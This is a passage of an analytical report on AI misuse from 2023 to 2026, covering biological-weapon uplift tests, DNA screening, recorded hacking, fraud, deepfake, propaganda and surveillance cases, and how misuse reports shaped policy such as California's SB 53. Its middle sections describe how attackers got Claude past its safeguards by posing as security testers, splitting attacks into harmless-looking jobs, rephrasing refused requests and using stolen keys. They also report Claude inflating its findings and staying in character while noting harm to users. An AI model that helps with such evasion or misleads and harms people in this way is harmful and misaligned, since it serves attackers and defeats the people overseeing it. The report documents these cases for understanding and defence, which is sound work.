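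But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. The models had often given bad advice on a step that needs no manual skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

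The 41 per cent figure may be too optimistic for the whole group, because the people who chose correctly may also have worked more carefully. The finding still makes the trial less reassuring. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could remove part of the barrier even if people's laboratory skills did not improve, though only a new laboratory trial with current models can show how much.

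### What developers found in their newest models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats its strongest models as past the first threshold, though it says it cannot be certain, and judges that none has reached the second. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said it was much less clear than before that its models were below the second threshold. It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

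Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how the company reached its verdict that September. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the virology exam, compared with 22.1 per cent for the experts. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

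In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist beat one specialist on every measure. Seven of nine participants said that they could not have done the task without the model. The results are inconclusive because there were only five teams and none worked without the model for comparison.

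Reviewers also found guessed quantities, errors of a factor of ten or more and overconfident plans. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught these mistakes, while others left them in their work. Beginners in the laboratory trial also had trouble recognising bad advice. Together, these findings suggest that a partly trained person currently gains more from a model than a complete beginner does.

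The same pattern held in November for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the second threshold but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would cross it. The complaint is fair, because a developer that sets no figure in advance can always call the latest increase too small.

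### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics point out that an attacker needs more than information. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, argued that a lack of tacit knowledge, equipment and materials would hold back most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology. Anyone making a biological weapon also needs a biological agent to start from. Participants in the laboratory trial were given the room, machines and ingredients, and more than nine in ten still failed to finish. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also gives the sceptics some support. In the 1990s it had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead.

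Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply for SecureBio that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with a supervisor, weeks without |
| Running a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
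| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer organisms.

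The laboratory trial supports part of this reply. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it within eight weeks. However, nearly everyone failed the later tasks, and most biology graduates had teachers who corrected their mistakes. Basic inexperience seems to be a weak barrier, and being unable to work out why an experiment has failed a stronger one. The virology exam is meant to measure this troubleshooting ability, which is also where models have improved most visibly.

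The rare wish to start a pandemic matters more when more people could act on it, though sceptics are right that AI does not create the wish. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, there would probably be no such person among 10,000 people with the skill to carry one out, but about ten among ten million.

Evidence of intent is hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases since the previous December in which people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic's caution that the cases did not show an imminent threat from its models' help, but the company saw them as signs that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely got around its access controls. A state laboratory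 already has the trained staff and equipment that the novices lacked. *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), ScholarPeer's summary of a policy analysis, reports that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme by other means.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools matter here as well as chatbots. They are trained on the sequences and structures of molecules instead of ordinary text, and they predict how a protein folds or propose a new one. Medical researchers use them to look for drugs and vaccines. The tools take more expertise to use than a chatbot, so they mainly extend what trained people can do.

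In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using an AI model to design a virus not found in nature. The virus infects bacteria, and viruses of this kind may one day treat infections. For chemical weapons, the best-known warning is an experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design model to search for toxicity instead of avoiding it. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that the model proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These existed only on a computer, and an attacker would still have to make one, which may be difficult or impossible. The same article reports that many scientists consider present precautions sufficient.

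Bengio and colleagues reported a survey of 375 of these tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Researchers at six universities, including Johns Hopkins and Oxford, warned in 2026 that developers often release new biological models without a basic safety assessment. Many tools come from academic groups that publish the weights, which nobody can recall after release. Misuse would also be harder for a classifier to detect in these tools than in a chatbot, because a request to redesign a protein contains no sentence that reveals its purpose.

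Some of the danger depends on the training data. The experts Bettelheim and Owens cite are most concerned about data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Restricting access to a small set of such data would leave most biological data open, and the restriction would take effect before anyone had trained a model.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone with a design, whether from a textbook or a model, still needs physical DNA. Most laboratories order it from companies that make it to specification. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. The company may fill a vaccine laboratory's order after a short delay but refuse one from an unknown customer with no institution.

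Like other defences outside the model, screening works whichever model the customer used. It also leaves the decision to people who can verify an address and call an employer. Governments place similar controls on chemical weapon ingredients, many of which the Chemical Weapons Convention lists.

Many of the largest DNA companies have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through an industry consortium. Voluntary screening puts these companies at a disadvantage because a company that skips the checks saves money and can fill orders faster. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for new rules to replace this policy. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening mandatory. In September 2026, *Anthropic report* (Gounder,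 2026) still described gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research.

AI may also weaken screening. Screening software checks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but AI design tools can propose sequences that look different and have the same function. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in 2025 and worked with screening companies on an update that restored most of the software's ability to detect such sequences.

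Anthropic has tested whether its models could design DNA that would pass screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic has little confidence in the test and plans to drop it, because the automatic grading can accept designs that would not work and reject some that might.

Other gaps in screening have nothing to do with AI. A company cannot tell what a customer has bought elsewhere unless companies share records. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. A laboratory that uses one places no order for a company to check, so the manufacturer would have to build screening into the machine.

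## 2023–2026: recorded misuse in hacking, fraud, propaganda and surveillance

AI-assisted hacking, fraud, propaganda and surveillance already have victims, and AI developers, police and security agencies have published their findings. No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, so the evidence on that danger comes mostly from tests.

Developers' reports describe misuse in the most detail. One of the fullest, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked its most notable cases and warns that they are not typical, so they show what attackers can do with AI but not how often they do it. A developer sees only the users of its own servers, so such reports omit misuse of open-weight models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in publishing these cases, because publishers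 of open weights cannot offer monitoring.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

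People chose the targets. A program then split each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to copies of Claude, which mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it, and decided which data to keep. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

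Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers said they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences, and each small job looked harmless by itself. Claude exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic estimated from the number and pace of requests that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it did not explain how it calculated the percentage from them. The figure does not measure uplift, because a well-funded state group might have entered the same networks by hiring more people.

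Several security specialists doubted the account. It named no victims and gave no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, for other defenders to look for in their own records. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold, speculative claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group, another security company, found it hard to believe that attackers got so much help from models that often refuse or fail honest users. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to have open models regulated out of existence.

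LeCun's charge is about Anthropic's motives and leaves open whether the attack happened. Tentler's doubt is more compatible with the report than it first seems, because most of the 30 attempts apparently failed. The complaint about evidence was fair, and Anthropic partly addressed it in its September 2026 report by publishing technical traces for many of the cases. Microsoft had already independently described the attack method used in one of them.

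### Hacking by smaller groups

By 2026 Anthropic was finding similar methods among criminals, a lone activist and another state's spies. The spies were a Russian-speaking group whose targets included Ukrainian officials and makers of drone parts. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. A person still chose each target. The group took emails from at least eight organisations and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

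Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it, collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours during one theft. AI agents did nearly all the work. An activist attacked European political parties and related organisations, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and built a website where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes a group that included two Chinese undergraduates. The group's AI agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's maker) in one month.

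These attackers all used techniques that defenders had seen before, but their attacks needed less labour, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018. More automation did not always mean more damage. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

How attackers reached Claude matters for any scheme that vets users. Some bought access from unauthorised resellers, and others stole the keys that paying customers use to connect their software to the model. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the victim's identity would not have helped, because the victim was a genuine customer. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed buyers' requests to a different model and collected their login details.

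All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none involving its more capable Fable and Mythos models and attributes this to their stricter safeguards. That explanation may be right, but the attackers did all this with less capable models.

Counts of misuse are scarcer than descriptions of individual cases. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3 per cent of them had used AI to make malicious software and similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The number of bans can rise either because misuse is spreading or because the company is getting better at detecting it.

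### What Britain's security agency saw in late 2026

Security agencies hear about attacks from victims, so they can also detect attacks made with open-weight models. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, but that there had been no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

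The attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs that let a model plan and carry out a break-in. Developers wrote these frameworks for companies that want to test their own defences. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to attackers combining such frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks search faster and more thoroughly than a person does, but they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness and thought that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks.

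The NCSC published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much attacks rose. Some of the reported rise may come from investigators learning to recognise the frameworks.

One victim was the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October. Cameron (2026) reported in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* that a spokesman called it an "AI-generated cybercampaign". The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified a framework called ARTEX, which anyone can download. According to Martin (2026) in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, investigators had found no broad theft of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission has not explained which parts of the attack AI performed.

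Objecting to the 2018 report, Ilia Kolochenko argued that little would change for five years and that attackers mostly exploit neglect of basic security. Both points have proved fairly accurate. But AI makes that neglect more dangerous, because an automated search can find in minutes a forgotten password that once went unnoticed for years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

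### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims of online crime, gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. The centre received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). These accounted for about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, AARP reports.

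| Type of fraud in 2025 | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | AI-linked share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7% |
| Fake jobs and applicants | $13 million | $363 million | 4% |
| Romance and false friendship | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Emails posing as a colleague or supplier | over $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1% |

The centre counted complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. This method misses a great deal, because someone who exchanged messages with a scammer for months usually cannot know whether a person or a program wrote them. The FBI thinks the figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

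SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for total losses to fraud in which AI played some part, but less so for the losses AI added, because many of these fraudsters could have taken the money without it. A victim might also mention AI only because the fraudster was selling shares in a fake AI company.

Trends in total losses and complaints also leave it unclear whether AI has increased fraud. FBI (2026) figures show losses to investment fraud rising from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025. Over the same two years, complaints of phishing and similar impersonation fell from 298,878 to 191,561. Losses to emails posing as a colleague or supplier grew by only 3 per cent, although cheap tailored messages and cloned voices seem ideal for this kind of fraud. Complaints are a poor measure of attempts, since filters stop many messages and most people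 ignore the rest. Still, the figures do not show that AI had multiplied every kind of online fraud by 2025.

AI's contribution is easier to see in individual cases. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the finance director and other colleagues were all deepfakes.

By contrast, a Chinese app studio took small sums from many people. It ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised real human matches, but Claude played the characters in about three of every four profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. They sent some 2.36 million messages, or about 94 for each person. Users paid to keep the conversation going. To reassure suspicious users, the studio hired people for jobs Claude could not do, such as live video calls.

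Claude's safeguards did little here because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few conversations, for example after someone mentioned a serious illness, the model's written reasoning included a note that the user might be harmed, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic did not report how much money the users lost.

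### Sexual deepfakes

Women and children are the main victims of sexual deepfakes. Deeptrace, a Dutch company that tracked forged video, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classified 96 per cent as pornographic. Everyone shown on the pornographic sites it studied was a woman, usually an actress or singer. At the time, making such a video took many pictures of the victim and some skill. Later apps could produce a fake nude from one ordinary photograph, which put schoolgirls, colleagues and former partners at risk as well.

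The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts find only some of the videos that exist, but a change in their methods is very unlikely to explain so large an increase.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's definition of sexualised included people in swimwear, and it did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented, so the number of victims is uncertain.

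Kapoor and colleagues warned about such images from open models, but Grok's image tool was hosted. The harm can be just as large when a provider controls a model and uses that control poorly. Unlike an open model's developer, Grok's owner could restrict the tool for everyone, and did so within weeks.

### Propaganda, and whether it persuades

Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes nine covert propaganda operations. One, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 invented news sites. It rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different readers, apparently according to who was paying. Another operator, in Bangladesh, wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce batches of false stories for rural viewers.

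Few people seem to have noticed most of this material. Anthropic rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content stuck in a single community) to six. It gave ratings to eight of the nine:

- one operation was in category one, three in category two and three in category three
- the highest, in category four, supplied pro-Russian material to a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast it every day.

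OpenAI had similar results in May 2024, when it placed none of the five operations it had stopped above category two.

The radio station already had listeners, as did the Russian state broadcasters that used Claude to write and translate news. The French agency had thousands of articles but almost no readers, so it was evidently not held back by the writing. However, low ratings are partly due to the companies themselves, which try to close accounts before an operation finds an audience and lose track of the material once it leaves their systems.

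In an experiment published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested whether propaganda written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, could persuade Americans. Among the 8,221 participants, 24.4 per cent of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read real foreign propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. Even an old model could therefore write nearly as persuasively as the professionals. But participants gave their opinions straight after reading, and they had agreed to read the articles, whereas a fake news site has to attract readers first.

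None of the nine cases includes a measurement of changed opinions or votes. Private deception, which needs no mass audience, may be a more worrying use. Operators linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved.

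### Surveillance and repression

The best evidence of software leading to mass detention dates from before the 2018 report. Chinese police files that journalists published in 2019 describe a data system in Xinjiang that flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested 706 more. The files do not show how much of the system used machine learning and how much used simple rules, such as flagging anyone with a certain app.

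Language models have since taken over work that used to need engineers and analysts. Anthropic found that a single consultant had used Claude to build a monitoring platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform was designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and to write a file on any phone number without requiring a court order. Anthropic closed the account but could not switch off the platform, which runs on the agency's own computers with a local model.

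Chinese users, some of whom Anthropic linked to police and state security offices, had Claude write daily reports on dissidents, religious leaders and protest organisers abroad. Claude refused one request for a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control". Two Iranian units used Claude to build tools for identifying social media users, and one analysed 155,216 posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts.

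These cases document the building of tools and the writing of files. Anthropic reports no arrest that followed from Claude's output, so it is conjecture that anyone went to prison because of these tools or files. Anthropic would rarely know, because a police force does not tell its software supplier what happened to the people on a list, and those people seldom learn how they got on it.

### Drones and other physical attacks

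Physical attacks are the least documented kind of misuse. Anthropic describes six projects related to conventional weapons. In one, a Russian freelance team wrote software for a swarm of explosive drones that would choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team trained the software on combat footage from Ukraine, tested it in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards, but there is no evidence that the swarm flew. In another, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired one. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

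Both groups already had hardware and expertise, and used AI in place of programmers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but the group hid the purpose of its work and spread it over separate sessions.

AI has played a smaller part in attacks that have hurt people. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives and steered by people blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a parade in Caracas. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that armed drones able to attack without a link to an operator had been used in Libya, but it did not establish that any had chosen a victim unaided. The soldier who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. According to OpenAI, the answers contained information already available on the internet, so they may have helped him little.

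### The 2018 scenarios compared with the record

| What Brundage and colleagues imagined | By December 2026 | Closest recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines deceive people with tailored messages and copied voices | Occurred | Dating apps with 4,700 artificial characters; the Arup video call |
| Criminals use automated flaw-finding to lock hundreds of millions of devices | In part | AI-run data theft and extortion, but no epidemic on that scale |
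| Software flags a citizen as a future troublemaker and police make an arrest | In part | Detentions in Xinjiang; a list of ten citizens written by Claude |
| Forged news and tailored messages distort politics | In part | Many campaigns, with no measured effect on votes |
| A robot recognises a minister and kills her | Did not occur | Drones steered by people in Caracas |

The scenarios in the 2018 report that came closest to happening need only a computer and a network connection. The robot assassin scenario also requires explosives, a working machine and access to the victim, none of which a language model supplies. In the malware scenario, criminals lagged a year or two behind large companies, but in 2026 hackers often used the same hosted models as their victims. The report has no separate scenario for sexual deepfakes.

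## 2023–2026: how reports on misuse reach governments and companies

No government had asked for the 2018 report on malicious use. Since 2023, governments have commissioned reports on advanced AI, and independent researchers have kept publishing their own. Citations are weak evidence of a report's influence, because an official who cites it may have made up their mind before reading it. The evidence is stronger if a law's drafters changed the text after a report came out and gave the report as their reason.

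### A scientific assessment without recommendations

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and called for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. The British government commissioned it and houses its secretariat in AISI, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Models change too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, so the team also publishes short updates. One of them, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time.

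More than 30 people write the report under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the panel. It gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to accept. Governments therefore cannot remove a finding, as they can when they approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. They also have not committed themselves to the report's findings.

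Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations and say their purpose is to support informed policymaking. This probably makes it easier for governments that want different rules, such as China's and the EU's, to take part. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, told China Daily that policymakers should try to understand the situation better whatever their policy views. Even so, the United States backed the first edition but not the second. The lack of recommendations also makes the report less useful to a minister, who learns that safeguards often fail but not whether to require tests, pay for better defences or do nothing.

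### From a veto to a law in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe but asked for rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He then asked three experts, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment (a think tank), to lead a report.

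In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a principle of "trust but verify" without endorsing any particular bill. They argued that because companies know most about their own models, the state should make them disclose what they know and let outsiders check it. They pointed to tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research, but did not claim that AI companies had the same motives.

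State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in February 2025. After the final report came out in June, his office changed the bill to "more closely align" with it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

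SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compares the bill with the report's recommendations and lists what legislators had cut.

| The report's recommendation | What SB 53 requires | Omitted, or cut from earlier drafts |
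|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices and risks | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a risk summary for each new model | Public disclosure of risks from models used only inside the company |
| Outside evaluation | Large developers explain how they use outside evaluators | Independent audits from 2030; legal protection for outside testers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks | Protection for contractors |
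| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too | Some kinds of incident that cause no harm |
| Thresholds that officials can update | A state department advises the legislature each year from 2027 | The Attorney General's power to change who is covered |

Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

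The changes after June are the best evidence that a report on these risks altered a law. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also calls the law "responsive to the recommendations", but a governor who commissioned a report has a reason to credit it. Parts of SB 53 are older than the report. SB 1047 already included whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presents the disclosure rules as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom might have signed a bill without SB 1047's compulsory audits even without the report. The report probably shaped the details of SB 53 and made it easier for Newsom to sign a second bill after vetoing the first.

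SB 53 exempts risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. This is consistent with the California report's advice that policymakers centre their decisions on marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of that report, had earlier worked with Kapoor on the marginal-risk test. But the committee lists the exemption among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents, so the scholars' argument and the companies' objections may both have led to it.

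### Citations without a visible effect

Bommasani and colleagues took their summary of AI's abilities and risks from the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Assembly committee quoted it at length. Neither document identifies a provision that legislators wrote differently because of the report. The report makes no recommendations, so its influence can't be traced by looking for them in laws.

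The clearest international case is the UN's scientific panel on AI. In 2024 an advisory board set up by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended such a panel, and the UN later created one, Common Dreams reports. Guterres had sought the advice, however, and may already have favoured the idea.

There is less evidence about companies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The law may have influenced them more than any report did, since a few jurisdictions were starting to require such practices.

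### A forecast of the first major attack

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* on 15 October 2026. The paper had no government sponsor to act on it. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. They end with two fictional scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI in hacking, biology or chemistry may occur.

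In the interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper counted an attack as major if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did over $1 billion of damage, the same thresholds as in SB 53. Casper hoped the paper would help prevent such an attack, or at least lead to a better-informed debate afterwards so that nobody could repeat the attack.

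Stating predictions in advance improves on the 2018 report, which did not present its scenarios as firm forecasts. But the nine predictions all describe how the same attack will happen. Nobody can score them if there is no attack, and if there is one, several may prove right or wrong together.

Casper expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This forecast rules out little except an attack using a closed model with good safeguards, and after an attack people will be inclined to describe any safeguards that failed as poor. The forecast would be easier to check if somebody rated each model's safeguards beforehand.

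*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a less dramatic forecast. It predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Both forecasts could be right, because a gradual rise in everyday use does not rule out one very large attack.

### Acting before the evidence is in

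Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* objects that many predicted threats come from speculative worst cases rather than demonstrated use, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The first point is fair, but the preference described in the second may be a reason to expect terrorists to use chatbots, which are cheap and take little training to use.

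Bommasani and colleagues reply that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is. Physicists can calculate an explosion's effects from well-tested theory, but no such theory predicts how many people will misuse a model. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues make a more modest case for imagining disasters. People tend to infer future risks only from past ones, so analysts never assign probabilities to some dangers. Writing scenarios systematically can help analysts identify more of these dangers, but they still have to find out how likely each one is.

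The California report recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory disclosure and incident reports. These rules impose a fairly small burden if the danger turns out to be small, and they help legislators write stricter rules if it turns out to be large. SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to give legislators anonymised summaries of incidents, starting in January 2027. This approach suits frequent harms better than rare catastrophes, because the first informative incident could itself be a catastrophe.

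Weak evidence can also reach legislators without its caveats. The Assembly committee's paragraph on biological weapons relied on a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots identified four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. No group attempted the exercise without chatbots for comparison. The committee did not mention controlled studies by RAND and OpenAI, which had found no statistically significant benefit from earlier models. Its concern may still have been justified, since models had improved by 2025, but its account was more one-sided than the research.

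### Company influence

OpenAI and DeepMind staff took part in the 2017 workshop that led to the 2018 report. Critics of such reports suspect that companies use them to win rules that suit their business. For example, a company that sells access to a closed model would gain from limits on open weights, and a large company can afford compliance costs that a small rival cannot.

Company staff were less involved in the later reports. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists none of its writers as working for a leading AI developer, though Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft. The California report's writers came from universities and the Carnegie Endowment. The usual argument for consulting AI companies is that they know things about their models that nobody else does.

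Companies also influence reports by supplying the evidence. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of weapons risks had grown during the spring of 2025, they relied largely on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Such statements reflect a company's caution as well as its test results, and outsiders often cannot repeat the tests. As a remedy, their report recommended independent evaluation, but SB 53 follows this part of its advice least.

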